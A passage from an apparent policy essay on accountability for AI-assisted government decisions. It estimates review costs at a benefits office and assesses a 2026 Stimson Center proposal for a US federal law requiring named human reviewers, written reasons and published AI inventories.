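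On this approach, the benefits office would need a fresh review only when someone appeals. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims a year, refuses 2,000 and receives appeals against 200 of those refusals. At three hours each, reviewing the appeals would take 600 hours, or less than four minutes per claim decided. Reviewing all 10,000 claims this way would take 30,000 hours. Software can send notices and attach the summary at almost no cost. Appeals would take more staff time if AI helped more people to write them, but some of those people would have been wrongly refused.

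The objection is stronger against paperwork that nobody uses. A rights assessment that officials copy from the previous one delays a service without protecting anyone. An agency could reasonably ask to drop such a form, but not to drop the notice or the appeal.

### A proposed federal law

*Don't Tread on Me*, a 2026 paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, proposes writing some of these protections into US federal law. It argues that government by AI is democratically legitimate only if identifiable people remain in charge of decisions that others can contest, and if schools teach people to use AI without giving up their own judgement. The paper includes the second condition because people who have lost the habit of questioning decisions would get little use from a right to challenge them.

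Congress would amend education laws so that schools' federal funding depended partly on teaching this kind of AI use. It would define which AI decisions count as "life-altering" and require a named person to review each one and give written reasons for approving or rejecting it. It would also require agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions, along with the criteria, known limitations and instructions for appealing.

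Reviewers would have to give written reasons for approvals as well as rejections, so they would not be rewarded for simply agreeing with the machine. A statute would also survive a change of president, which M-25-21 might not. Agencies already publish AI inventories, so the main improvement would be to add information that an affected person could act on.

The phrase "decisions made by AI" is the weak point. If an official makes the decision after reading a model's summary, an agency could argue that the law does not apply, and the most common uses of language models would again be exempt. Congress could avoid this by covering any decision in which AI materially shaped what the official saw. That would cover far more cases, so Congress would probably have to require written reasons only for adverse decisions and a sample of the rest.

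The Stimson Center expects critics to argue that safeguards would slow the United States in its technological race with China. It replies that winning also means keeping government accountable and people able to think for themselves, and that its proposals would not slow innovation. But it does not estimate the cost to agencies, and Congress would have to fund enough named reviewers to examine every life-altering decision properly.
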